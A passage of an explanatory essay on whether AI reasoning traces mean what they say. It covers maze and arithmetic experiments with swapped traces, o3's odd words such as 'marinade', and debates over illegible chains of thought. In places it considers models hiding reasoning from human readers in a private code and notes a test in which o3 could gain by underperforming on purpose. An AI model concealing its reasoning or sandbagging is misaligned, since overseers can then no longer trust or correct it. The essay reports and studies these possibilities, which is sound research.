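Here *g* is the number of steps from the start and *h* is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal. The algorithm writes a "create" line when it adds a cell to the list and a "close" line when it has finished with one. A program can therefore check each line and reject the trace if, for example, it enters a wall or closes a cell that it never created.

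The researchers trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. For some models, the training data contained only each maze and its correct path. For others, it also contained the correct A* trace. For a third group, the researchers shuffled the traces, so each maze and its correct path came with a trace of the search through some other maze. The table gives the percentage of mazes each model solved. Wilson mazes have no loops, while Searchformer-style mazes and the cave-like "Drunkard's Walk" mazes can have them.

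| Mazes in training | Traces in training | Wilson | Drunkard's Walk | Searchformer-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None | 10.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Correct | 79.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Searchformer-style | Correct | 40.8 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Searchformer-style | Swapped | 45.8 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they solved these mazes about as well as, or better than, the models trained on correct traces. Their advantage was largest on some of the unfamiliar mazes. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct paths raised the swapped Wilson model's accuracy on Wilson mazes to 99.5%, while none of its traces became valid. It also raised the accuracy of the Searchformer-style model trained on correct traces from 56.2% to 89.1% on its own kind of maze, but the share of that model's correct answers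 with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

In *Position* (2025), Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues use these results to argue that people shouldn't treat such tokens as thoughts. The results show that a model can benefit from training on traces whose content is useless for the problem. But a model that sees only swapped traces can learn that they never bear on the answer and find the path by other means, so the results don't show that a model trained on correct traces also ignores their content. To test that, researchers would have to change a correct trace and see whether the model's path changes too, as Zhu and colleagues did with carries.

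A further experiment fits this reading. The researchers swapped only some of the traces in a smaller set of 50,000 mazes. Accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the swapped proportion approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. One possible reason is that a model can learn to use traces that are always relevant, or to ignore traces that never are, but has more trouble when the two kinds are mixed and it can't distinguish them.

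The outcome was also different for a model that already knew English. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the A* steps written as English sentences. It solved 99.7% of new Wilson mazes after training without traces, 100% with correct traces and 98.0% with swapped ones, so traces had hardly any room to help. On a harder type of maze with long corridors, the figures were 78.2%, 99.3% and 76.6%, so correct traces helped a great deal and swapped ones didn't help at all. Valmeekam and colleagues describe these results as largely consistent with their main findings, but the results look more like evidence that a trace's content matters for this model. On the Drunkard's Walk mazes, however, the model trained without traces did best, solving 61.5%, compared with 53.4% for correct traces and 38.1% for swapped ones.

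### What happens when problems get deeper

Puduppully and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the maze study, repeated the swap with school mathematics in September 2026. They used iGSM, a program that generates word problems along with a record of which quantities depend on which. One problem gives facts about manatees in a salt marsh and asks how many organs the marsh has in total. The trace defines one quantity at a time and gives each a letter. For example, it defines *w* = 18 and then *A* = 3 + *w* = 21. All the arithmetic is modulo 23 to keep the numbers small, so 21 + 18 becomes 16.

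They trained models of 124 million parameters from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations, then tested them on problems with as many as 23. Besides swapping traces, they scrambled the tokens in the opening sentences of some traces and left the later sentences intact. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Traces in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
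| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| All scrambled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The swapped traces were almost useless on problems with 20 or more operations, since a model that always answered 0 would score about 15%. The 81.7% for familiar problems comes mostly from short ones. The swapped model solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, but only 30% of those with eleven. It also did slightly worse than the model with no trace, so the swapped traces didn't help here even on easy problems.

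Scrambling the first 10% of sentences made no real difference to accuracy, even though the checking program rejected every trace. This is limited evidence that the meaning of a trace doesn't matter, because most of each trace stayed readable and the model might have been able to pick out the names and values it needed from the scrambled part. Scrambling more sentences reduced accuracy, but with 30% scrambled, the model still got 74.9% of the 15-operation problems right, three times as many as with no trace.

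The two studies made the test problems unfamiliar in different ways. The new mazes had a different layout but the same 30 × 30 grid, whereas the new mathematics problems needed more steps in sequence. Puduppully and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for the difference in results. The limit on how many dependent steps a model can carry out in one pass through its layers also supports this explanation. When a calculation exceeds that limit, the model has to write down intermediate results, and those results have to belong to the problem it is solving.

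The model without traces solved only 10% of Wilson mazes. Swapped traces may have helped so much partly by acting as filler, since an A* trace can run to thousands of tokens. The maze study compared swapped traces with no traces, but it didn't test this explanation by comparing them with rows of dots.

Both studies used small models that had never learned English, so "create" and "define" had no earlier meaning for them. Both show that a model can give a correct answer after an incorrect trace.

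### A valid trace and a faithful one

A trace is valid if its steps follow from the problem and lead to the answer. It is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model produced that answer. The checking programs in the maze and mathematics studies measure validity because they compare the trace with the problem, not with the model's internal computation.

The multiplication 7967 × 1000 shows how a trace can be valid without being faithful. Before the researchers changed the carry, every line of the working could be correct, yet the model seems to have got the product by copying the number instead of following the working. A trace can also be faithful but invalid. If a model misreads a quantity, writes down the wrong value, uses it in the next step and then multiplies by zero, the answer may be right and the trace faithful, even though the trace contains an error.

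Puduppully and colleagues found that only 0.5% of the clean model's correct answers came with an invalid trace on problems with 15 operations, but 31.6%, or 750 traces, did on problems with 23. The program couldn't parse 352 of those traces. In 234, a step used the wrong quantity but the value was still right, for example when two quantities both equal 21 and the model uses one in place of the other. In another 119, a later multiplication by zero cancelled a wrong value.

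The program correctly rejects a step that reads the wrong quantity, since the model would have made an error if the two values had been different. But many of these traces are much more like a person's working with an ordinary slip in it than like the swapped traces, which are about a different problem. So 31.6% isn't an estimate of how often the trace had nothing to do with the answer.

Kudo and colleagues came closer to testing faithfulness. They changed activations during the trace and found that the answer changed, so they call the traces faithful, at least for their arithmetic problems. But an answer can depend on a trace that leaves out important parts of the computation. Other researchers test for such omissions by putting a hint in the prompt. If the model follows the hint without mentioning it, the trace is unfaithful, even if every step in it is valid.

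Inferring a model's plans from what a trace leaves out is also risky. The iGSM traces usually compute only the quantities needed for the answer, and earlier researchers took this as a sign of planning. Puduppully and colleagues trained another model on valid traces that computed every quantity in the problem. On 15-operation problems, 40.2% of its traces contained no unnecessary quantities, compared with 99.9% for the original model. The original model's traces were therefore brief largely because of its training examples.

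### A whiteboard and no memory

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) describes traces in a way that makes sense of much of this evidence. In this description, a trace is like a whiteboard used by someone who has to solve a problem but loses their memory every ten seconds. In each interval, they can read the board and add one word. They would probably write down intermediate results, do some of the calculation in their head and perhaps use abbreviations that only they understand. Someone else who read the board could easily misinterpret it.

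A language model works similarly, because each cycle adds one token and the next starts from the longer text. Software keeps earlier activations to save time, but the model could recompute them all from the tokens, so only the text has to carry over from one cycle to the next. Levy and colleagues call the text the state of the computation, and they warn against two assumptions about it.

One is that the state is a complete account. They use the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number comes from the earlier ones by the formula

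*C*ₙ = *C*₀*C*ₙ₋₁ + *C*₁*C*ₙ₋₂ + … + *C*ₙ₋₁*C*₀.

For example, 42 = 1 × 14 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 14 × 1. A program that writes out the sequence needs the earlier numbers written down, but they don't show the multiplications and additions. The program could also compute two numbers at a time and write down only the second.

The other assumption is that the model uses the symbols as a reader would. A program could write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 instead, subtracting 10 from each number before it calculates and adding 10 to the result. The program would work just as well, but anyone who read the numerals literally would misunderstand them. Levy and colleagues think a sentence such as "I need to reconsider this approach" could also be a code for something else.

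The shifted numbers are hard to reconcile with their conclusion that text and state are completely different kinds of thing that happen to share the same tokens. In that program, "24" stands for fourteen. If the program had written "25" there, it would have made a mistake, and a reader who knew the rule could find it. So a numeral in a private code still has content, unlike a password, which can be any string and doesn't have to be right about anything.

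A conceptual role theorist has a good case that a token that works as a variable thereby has content. The "4" that the researchers inserted into 8493 × 7 combined with other numerals as four does, and by the standard of the multiplication it was the wrong carry. But the role doesn't determine everything that people might take the numeral to be about. There are 14 ways to divide a hexagon into triangles by joining its corners, and also 14 ways to put brackets around a product of five factors. A program that computes Catalan numbers, which count both, works the same way whichever of these a person wants to count. The role of "14" may be enough for it to mean fourteen, but a connection to hexagons has to come from the question or from whoever asked it.

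Someone who thinks meaning requires intentions will reject even the modest claim that "14" means fourteen for the program. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could treat the numerals as they treat the outputs of an AND gate, which people can choose to interpret as truth values. Changing a value can show whether the ordinary reading or some other code fits the way the model uses the token, but it can't settle whether meaning requires intentions.

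### Does the ordinary reading predict the answer?

A reader who took the shifted sequence 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 at face value and applied the Catalan formula would expect 1,002 next, but the program writes 52. This suggests testing whether a trace means what it appears to mean by reading it in the ordinary way, predicting what should follow, and comparing the prediction with what the model does.

By this test, the ordinary reading does well on the multiplication traces, correctly predicting the effect of an altered value about three quarters of the time. It also does fairly well on the clean iGSM model, even on problems beyond the model's training. On problems with 23 operations, the model answered correctly in 94% of cases with a valid trace and 32% of those with an invalid one. A valid trace was therefore strong evidence of a correct answer, but inferring a valid trace from a correct answer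 was much less reliable.

The maze models give more reason for caution. Even the Wilson model trained on correct traces output a different path from the one its trace implied in about one in six cases where the trace followed the rules of A* to the goal. For the models trained on swapped traces, reading the trace doesn't help predict the path, because the trace describes a different maze.

Some models don't write words between question and answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, studied two such methods, Coconut and CODI, which feed the final activation at one position directly back in as the next input. On school mathematics problems, a small CODI model got 42.2% right. The same base model got 41.6% with written steps and 16.8% with no reasoning.

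Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for the expected steps in these vectors by finding the vocabulary tokens that each vector scored highest. For a problem about time spent on puzzles, the expected steps were 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. Where the models needed the vectors, the researchers recovered the expected steps for 71 to 93% of correct answers, but only 24 to 36% of incorrect ones. They were searching for steps they already had in mind, so some matches were probably due to chance, and both methods train on written solutions. Still, the stored values often corresponded to steps a person would write, even though the training didn't require the models to put them into words.

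Most deployed models write their traces in ordinary language, and nobody has a program that can check these as strictly as the trace of an A* search. Levy and colleagues cite their earlier finding that people are poor at identifying which steps in a trace depend on which others, so a trace that seems easy to follow may give readers false confidence. But they suggest that training on so much human text may incline models to use words with their ordinary meanings. A model that already connects "carry the 2" with adding 2 would have to learn a new code to use the phrase for anything else. RLVR doesn't penalise such a code, but it gives the model no direct reason to adopt one unless it leads to more correct answers.

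## Do the strange words in some reasoning traces mean anything?

The best-known example of strange words in reasoning traces comes from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. In its traces, o3 uses "disclaim", "illusions", "overshadow", "marinade" and "vantage" far more often than people do. Sometimes it uses one of these words where an English speaker would use a different one, and a reader can guess the meaning. Other times it repeats several of them in long runs that seem meaningless.

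### How often the words occur

Bronson Schoen and colleagues described this vocabulary in an appendix to their 2025 paper *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. According to a later post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, they compared each word's frequency in the traces with its frequency in general web text from 2017 and looked for extreme outliers. 1a3orn writes that "marinade" was 8,344 times as frequent as in ordinary text when o3 worked on science questions, and 6,943 times as frequent in tests of whether the model behaves as its developers want. 1a3orn also gives a figure for "overshadow", which reportedly reached about 60,000 times its web frequency on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions.

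Ratios like these sound more dramatic than they are, because the words are rare in ordinary text. If a word occurred once in ten million words of web text, a ratio of 8,344 would mean about one occurrence in every 1,200 words of a trace. Still, the figures show that the vocabulary is a real habit and not a few cherry-picked oddities. They don't show whether the words mean anything, since meaningless words can be frequent too.

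Some uses are easy to follow. In one trace, o3 writes that something "overshadows user instruction because developer-level instructions outrank user instructions". Here "overshadows" clearly means "overrides", because the reason comes straight after. "They may test overshadow" is harder to understand, since "overshadow" is now a noun with no obvious content. "We can elegantly pick overshadow to appear not incompetent" reads better without the word. The words in "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade" don't form a sentence that any of them could add meaning to.

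Readers on LessWrong, the online forum where much of this discussion took place, disagreed about whether the "overrides" example counts. " Overshadow" and " overshadows" share no tokens, so the model could use one strangely and the other normally. But Busigin and Pinter found that models often rebuild a split word internally, so a habit could apply to the word and not only to one vocabulary entry. A transcript that 1a3orn reproduces also suggests this. An editorial note in it lists "overshadows", "illusion" and "disclaim" among the words that o3 repeated more than ten times.

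### A sudoku puzzle with extra words

One LessWrong user put the odd words in a prompt for o3 to invent a sudoku puzzle that teaches some number theory, inserting phrases such as "marinade disclaim illusions" and "vantage overshadow overshadow" at the ends of sentences. The trace contained discussion of the puzzle but no mention of the extra words. The user then replaced them with other single tokens, including "glitch", "quantum", "neural" and "buffer". This time the trace included a comment on "glitch quantum glitch syntax" that treated it as a stylistic choice.

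The user tentatively hypothesized from this that the odd words work as padding, pushing the model's activations in some simple direction without having a meaning or following rules of grammar. That would make them similar to filler dots, except that researchers chose the dots, while o3 learned its vocabulary in training.

A second user couldn't repeat the result cleanly. With the same "glitch" prompt, o3's only comment was about using fewer digits "for a more glitchy feel". A glitch-themed sudoku is a more natural idea than a disclaim-themed one, which might explain why o3 responded to one set of words and not the other. The second user also tried near-synonyms of the odd words, such as "renounce" for "disclaim" and "vista" for "vantage". o3 briefly mentioned "renouncing references", though the prompt had said nothing about references. Users see only a summary of the trace, so o3 may have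 commented on the odd words in a part the summary left out. The experiment gives the padding hypothesis very little support because it had only a handful of runs and no count of how often each reaction occurred.

A clear result would not have settled much either. Training data contains plenty of junk, such as stray links and badly copied web pages, and language models usually do best to ignore it. A model might therefore ignore a word in a user's message even if the same word does something in the trace.

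nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on language models, tried a more direct approach and asked o3 to think about a string of eight odd words until it had figured them out. o3 counted letters, looked for ciphers and listed synonyms ("soak" for "marinade", "split" for "parted"). Then it fell into a loop and wrote the same 14-word phrase, made up of those very words, 14 times. At no point did it connect the phrase it was studying with what it was writing.

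Even the model that produces the odd words can't say what they mean, so they do poorly by the standard of uptake. Schoen replied that a model's failure to explain its trace doesn't show that it can't use the trace. That's fair, since people use grammar they can't explain. But the loop and the attempted explanation occurred in the same trace, so the failure can't be due to a difference between what o3 reads from a user and what it writes for itself.

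The user who proposed that the words were simple padding also provided the strongest evidence against it. In the published transcripts of one test, where o3 could benefit from doing badly on purpose, the token " marinade" occurs 114 times, 100 of them at the end of the exact phrase "—they parted disclaim marinade". Arbitrary filler would not explain why the same four words recur in the same order, and the user withdrew the claim that they were pure padding.

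A fixed order isn't good evidence of meaning either, since a verbal tic can have one too. The phrase might mean something as a whole without each word contributing a meaning of its own, as with "large" in "by and large". To pass the commutation test, "marinade" would also need a contrasting alternative, and it has none in 88% of its occurrences here.

### Six explanations

In October 2025, 1a3orn proposed six explanations for strange reasoning traces and listed the evidence we would expect if each were true. The explanations are compatible, and several could apply at different points in training.

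| Explanation | If someone removes the odd words | Where they should occur | Word frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new language that is better for solving problems | Accuracy falls a great deal | No specific prediction | They follow the Zipf-Mandelbrot law |
| Spandrels, useless by-products of successful reasoning | Accuracy falls slightly or not at all | After reasoning that tends to succeed | They needn't follow the law |
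| Context refresh, in which filler breaks up a repetitive line of thought | Accuracy falls somewhat, at least over several attempts | In large blocks, and less in models that can use tools | They needn't follow the law |
| Deliberate concealment from human readers | No specific prediction | Mostly where people are likely to check the trace | No specific prediction |
| Natural drift, with no benefit | No specific prediction, but penalising odd language should cost nothing | No specific prediction | No specific prediction |
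| Conflict between two learned habits | No specific prediction | On unusual questions, with no large increase during training | No specific prediction |

Only the first explanation requires the words to carry content that helps solve the problem. The concealment explanation also requires them to mean something, at least to the model. 1a3orn doubts that explanation, and the frequencies for "marinade" support the doubt. If o3 used the word to hide its reasoning, one would expect it to appear more often in tests about deception than on science questions, but it appears more often on the science questions. This isn't conclusive, since a model could conceal things everywhere to avoid giving itself away, but one word is weak evidence for such an elaborate policy.

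The conflict explanation also fits the evidence badly. If the strange words came from two competing habits interfering with each other, they should become rarer with training, just as people improve with practice at tasks that confuse them at first. Schoen and colleagues found that unusual terminology instead increased during the stage of reinforcement learning that trains a model to solve problems.

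DeepSeek rewarded its reasoning model R1 for keeping its trace in one language and reported a slight loss of performance. From this, 1a3orn infers that drift alone can't be the full explanation. But mixing Chinese and English is quite different from repeating "marinade", so the finding is weak evidence about o3.

The spandrel explanation depends on the fact that RLVR can reinforce useless words along with useful ones. In a common method, each token's credit is roughly its attempt's reward minus the average reward for all attempts at the problem. If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so each token in the correct attempts gets 0.75 and each token in the others gets −0.25. A useless word that occurs once in every attempt gets a total of 2 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 = 0. RLVR reinforces it only if it occurs more often in correct attempts, by chance or because it tends to follow good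 reasoning. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who keeps wearing the red socks he won in.

There's some evidence that this happens in other models. Meta's researchers, who trained a model to write code, noted that gibberish usually lowers the reward and becomes rarer at first, but can increase later when some attempts containing it succeed. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a project from the autumn 2025 round of the SPAR research programme, trained smaller versions of R1 on mathematics. Several set-ups produced both high accuracy and nonsensical tokens, especially set-ups with a high sampling temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random.

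In one transcript, o3 repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, writes "Ok I'm going insane" and "Let's step back", and then returns to the task. 1a3orn suggests that such loops might refresh the context by pushing an unproductive line of thought far enough back for a new one to start. A simpler explanation is that models easily get stuck in repetition and sometimes get out of it. The transcript is consistent with both explanations. To tell them apart, researchers would have to remove the loop and see whether o3 still steps back.

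### Removing what readers can't follow

The obvious experiment is to stop o3 from producing the words. Some services let a user add a number *b* to a token's score *s*, which makes the token's weight in the next-token calculation exp(*s* + *b*). A large negative *b* effectively bans the token. According to forum users, OpenAI doesn't offer this setting for its reasoning models. Anyone can download and alter gpt-oss-120b, but it doesn't have the odd vocabulary, so researchers outside OpenAI can't use it for the test either.

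Arun Jose studied other reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025). GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored each trace, giving higher scores to text that was harder to read. For R1, Jose collected three traces for each of 100 GPQA questions with the answer choices removed. The traces scored 4.30 on average, and 29.4% scored above 7. Accuracy fell when he removed illegible parts of traces, and he took this as a sign that the models made some use of text that people can't follow.

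Jose pointed out that a fall in accuracy after removing the tokens is hard to interpret, because removal leaves the model with unfamiliar text. Lowe and colleagues gave the same warning about deleting messages between agents. Jose's view was close to the spandrel explanation. He thought the tokens weren't part of the reasoning but might still help a little, perhaps by giving the model extra positions to compute at. If so, he would expect removal to lower accuracy slightly.

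Replacing the illegible text with a readable paraphrase would be a better test of meaning than removing it. If the paraphrase works as well as the original, the content probably mattered rather than the odd form. Schoen says Jose's paper reports some cases in which paraphrasing restored performance. Those cases are evidence that the text had meaning, but a paraphrase written by another model might also add reasoning that wasn't in the original.

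A more basic doubt is whether R1's training caused the illegible text at all. R1 is an open model that many companies host, and a faulty set-up can make it produce what nostalgebraist calls "token soup", a jumble of unrelated words. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), nostalgebraist reran Jose's code with a different host.

| | Jose's host | Second host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.30 | 2.28 |
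| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No trace from the second host scored above 5. The biggest difference in accuracy was on the questions where Jose's traces had been least legible, with average scores of 7 or more. R1 got 78% of these wrong with the first host and 48% wrong with the second. Both hosts seem to have used a version of R1 with the same reduced numerical precision, so precision doesn't explain the gap. It seems much more likely that the first host was running the model badly.

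Jose called the rerun convincing and agreed that his paper lacks good evidence for some of its claims. He added that GPT-4o had probably given high scores to some traces that were only hard to follow. But he didn't think the rerun showed that illegible text is useless, because such text could be worse than clear reasoning and still better than nothing. nostalgebraist agreed that the experiment compares illegible reasoning only with legible reasoning, and suspected that R1's gibberish didn't help at all, but hadn't tested this.

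Jose had also drawn 100 traces for each of 100 questions to see whether the more legible ones were more often right. Overall, legibility and accuracy had very little relation, though on individual questions accuracy often rose or fell as legibility increased. This is roughly what we would expect if most illegible passages neither help nor harm, but a mixture of helpful and harmful passages could also produce it. The host could have affected this result too.

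### Is o3 the rule or the exception?

With much of the R1 evidence in doubt, Schoen and nostalgebraist returned to o3 in a long debate on LessWrong in 2026. Schoen argues that a model's words tend to drift from their ordinary meanings when training rewards only the final answer and nothing keeps the trace readable. nostalgebraist thinks o3 is unusual and that its strange language came from the details of one rather messy training process.

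Schoen cites examples from several developers. DeepSeek trained its first experiment, R1-Zero, without first showing it examples of readable reasoning, and its traces mixed languages and were hard to read. When DeepSeek made R1, it added such examples, along with the reward for keeping to one language. Schoen also cites Meta's report of gibberish. Schoen thinks the traces of Anthropic's Claude models read like polished English because Anthropic's training has pushed them to, intentionally or not.

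nostalgebraist replies that nothing from any other developer comes close to o3. Models from Google, xAI, DeepSeek, Qwen and others write traces that are much nearer to ordinary English, and some of those models are more capable than o3. If strange language were the normal result of this training, it's surprising that no other developer has ended up with it by following a simple recipe and not worrying about legibility. nostalgebraist suggests that the starting point matters a lot, so that a model that begins reinforcement learning with clear reasoning tends to keep it.

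Evidence from Anthropic's models does not settle the matter. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic said that it had stopped rewarding traces directly by Claude 4.5, yet the newer models' traces stayed just as clear. But those models had also trained on traces from older ones, and it later emerged that the systems that assign rewards had accidentally seen the traces in some training episodes. Schoen thinks this accident should make people favour the explanation that reward pressure keeps traces clear. nostalgebraist doubts that occasional exposure would be enough, especially when the systems had no instructions about what to do with the trace.

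nostalgebraist's best objection is that Schoen's view seems to fit any result. If a model's traces are strange, they support the view, and if they're clear, the developer must have done something to keep them clear. Schoen denies treating the evidence this way and points to R1-Zero, where the developer described both the problem and what it did about it. Even that example is a little awkward, because Jose's grader scored R1-Zero at 4.59 and R1 at 4.30, which is not much of an improvement, although both scores may have the same problem with hosting.

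Schoen and nostalgebraist have fairly similar views on o3's loops. Schoen is almost certain that repeated identical sequences serve no function, and just as certain that some other uses of the odd words do serve one. nostalgebraist also thinks the loops are useless, but accepts that there is no sharp line between them and uses that may help, and that banning the words outright would probably disrupt the model.

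Schoen's most interesting evidence comes from traces OpenAI released from a version of o3 that had been through reinforcement learning on problem solving but not yet through safety training. Odd vocabulary was already common in them, but loops such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" were much rarer. Safety training then included practice on example traces, and Schoen infers that this made o3 repeat itself. This surprised him, because he had understood from OpenAI that safety training had little effect on legibility.

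If he's right, several of the six explanations need revising for the loops. The spandrel and context-refresh explanations both depend on the loops having become common during RLVR because they accompanied correct answers, or even helped to produce them. That isn't necessary if the model mostly learned the loops later, by imitating example traces. The odd words outside the loops still need an explanation. nostalgebraist accepts the finding about repetition but points out that even the earlier version of o3 produced traces that were much harder to read than any other model's.

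### Foreign words and bad abbreviations

GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI model for programming, kept some of o3's vocabulary. Excerpts of their traces published by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, include "marinade" and "illusions". GPT-5 also began writing a few quotation marks where a word should be, for example after "We'll". The same excerpt contains "Now overshadow", "Now sedation" and "Now Balanced" as complete sentences. Since such different words, or no word at all, can follow "Now" or "We'll" in a trace about writing code, the choice of word seems unlikely to matter there, but testing this would require swapping the words and checking whether the code changes.

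The strange words may have become less common since then. Two published traces from GPT-5.2 don't contain them, but that is a very small sample, and OpenAI has published little of its newer models' reasoning.

GPT-5.3-Codex, from February 2026, is odd in a different way because it sometimes uses non-Latin scripts in its reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in these scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. Apollo reports that the foreign words often make sense as substitutes for the key English words in a sentence, but that they're also more common when the model is stuck in a loop.

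Some substitutions make sense, as one would expect if the words were signs. DeepSeek V3.2, an open model from another developer, sometimes writes 至少, Chinese for "at least", in the middle of an English sentence where "at least" fits. Anyone who reads both languages can predict how the reasoning should continue, which nobody can do with "parted disclaim marinade". In another trace the model wrote 也不知到, a misspelling of 也不知道 ("also don't know") that sounds the same. People make this mistake when they type Chinese by sound, because 到 and 道 are both pronounced *dào*. The model doesn't type, so it probably learned the error from people's writing, along with the meaning.

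DeepSeek V3.2 also invents abbreviations. In puzzles about the order of events named after animals, its trace may define "Dg" as "Dog" and "Fs" as "Fish". These abbreviations clearly have meaning, since the trace defines them and then uses them accordingly. But they don't save tokens. "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each, while "Dg" and "Fs" are two each. One passage in this shorthand took 92 tokens, and the same passage with the full words took 89. The model seems to be imitating human notes, in which abbreviations do save time. A new form can therefore have a clear meaning without being more useful to the model than ordinary words, which is a reason to treat meaning and usefulness as separate questions.

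### Word by word

"Disclaim" is the strange word most likely to mean something. In a trace from before safety training, o3 works out how ChatGPT would answer if asked whether its developers were overseeing it. o3 writes that ChatGPT is designed to "disclaim illusions of oversight" and concludes that the expected answer is "no". This conclusion follows if "disclaim" means "deny", which is close to its dictionary meaning. Elsewhere o3 writes "They disclaim:" before a warning about what will happen to models that do too well, so there the word seems to mean "state" or "warn". Both uses involve some kind of declaration. A researcher could test the first reading by replacing "disclaim" with "deny" and checking whether o3 reaches the same answer.

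"Vantage" sometimes has a recognisable sense too. An o3 trace includes a concern that someone "can inspect vantage of conversation", where the word apparently means a view of the conversation. In a chemistry trace, "Let's create vantage" introduces a description of a molecule's shape, so the word could mean a way of looking at the problem. A few lines away, the same trace has "vantage illusions parted", which neither meaning explains.

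"Parted" may sometimes be just a mistake for "part", as when o3 writes that using code is "parted of conversation". The word would still have a meaning in those places, just as a wrong Chinese character does. "Myself", which o3 also overuses, often seems to refer to the writer of the trace as distinct from ChatGPT, which speaks to the user. Schoen thinks this use is fairly consistent. nostalgebraist finds that "Myself" can usually be replaced with "I" or "we", but it would still have an ordinary meaning in that case.

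The evidence that "illusions" means anything is weaker. As the object of "disclaim", it can mean something like a false impression, but o3 also writes "Use bridging illusions" in the chemistry trace, where there is no apparent false impression. The word may have meaning only as part of the longer phrase.

No single meaning of "overshadow" fits its uses as a verb, a noun and a whole sentence. "Overshadows" is clear when it means "overrides", and it would be worth testing whether the bare form "overshadow" ever has that meaning.

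There is very little evidence about what "marinade" means. In the chemistry trace, "Let's marinade" could mean "let's think it over", since people talk about letting an idea marinate. But the next line is "Ok", and nothing in the reasoning shows that any deliberation took place.

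## How does training change what a word signals?

Researchers can trace how a model's use of a word changed during training if the developer releases checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at successive points in training. Historical linguists do something similar when they compare texts from different periods. Outsiders can't trace "marinade" this way because OpenAI hasn't released o3's checkpoints, but they can trace "wait", which many reasoning models write just before they reconsider a step. "Wait" is also an easier case because it clearly had a meaning to begin with.

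### Where "wait" comes from

Grammaticalization is the process that turned "going to" into a marker of the future. A word that goes through it usually becomes more frequent, settles into a fixed position and gets shorter, as in "gonna". It also tends to lose some of its meaning, which linguists call bleaching.

In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured these tendencies in 120 model endpoints (released or final models) while the models solved mathematics problems. They counted "wait" in every spelling, how often it opened a sentence, and how often it appeared in the full form "Wait," with a capital letter and a comma.

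The comparison across models suggests that reinforcement learning did not teach R1-Zero to use "wait" and similar words, although DeepSeek had reported that they became several times more frequent during its training. A base model here is one that has finished its general training on text but not the later stages.

| Training | Models that write "wait" afterwards | Median uses per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
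| Reinforcement learning on a base model without the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, from a base model without the word | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Later training of a base model that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

The 18 runs in the top row raised accuracy by a median of 42.9 percentage points, so models can get much better at mathematics while almost never writing "wait". One 32-billion-parameter model wrote the word 4 times in about 2.4 million tokens, and its accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, partly because the base model did badly with the prompt format.

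The exception was a small Qwen3 model that wrote "wait" 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens after reinforcement learning, though its base model wrote it once in 434,190 tokens. Kou and colleagues suspect that the word was already latent in the base model, because Qwen3's early training used extra reasoning and synthetic text. They can't tell whether that text included reasoning traces. The one fine-tuned model that hardly uses "wait" opens sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead, which suggests that models learn whichever words appear in their example traces.

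In OLMo-3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, "Wait" occurred about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens throughout general training, then 4.03 times after mid-training, a later stage whose data included reasoning traces. In a small blind check, human annotators judged that 2 of 27 uses from the general stage expressed second thoughts, compared with 15 of 27 after mid-training. These results date the change to mid-training but don't identify the documents responsible.

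Reinforcement learning further changed how the model used "wait". In one OLMo-3 run, the word's frequency rose from 4.9 per 1,000 tokens to a peak of 17.0 and ended at 12.4. The share written "Wait," fell from 88.9% to 37.5% as the model more often omitted the comma, and sentences that began with the word shortened from 11.8 words to 6.1. Its position hardly changed, because about 89% of uses already opened a sentence. On one problem, the base model wrote "wait" 10 times, once in "Wait, is that correct?" The final model wrote it 36 times, including in "Wait, 2 is 2/1", which restates a value that was already correct.

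Reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model overuse a word until it signals less, as it seems to have done here. When Kou and colleagues trained the same base model with their own recipe for 400 steps, the frequency of "Wait" fell to 0.81 times its original level, whereas the developer's recipe had raised it to 1.58 times by that point. They also taught a small Qwen model to use the word by fine-tuning it on 512 correct traces with sentences that opened with "Wait,". The model then wrote it 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the word didn't appear in about 3 million tokens of output, and the model's accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. A control with a longer response limit gave nearly the same result, so the word didn't disappear merely because training favoured short answers.

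### A more sensitive and more liberal alarm

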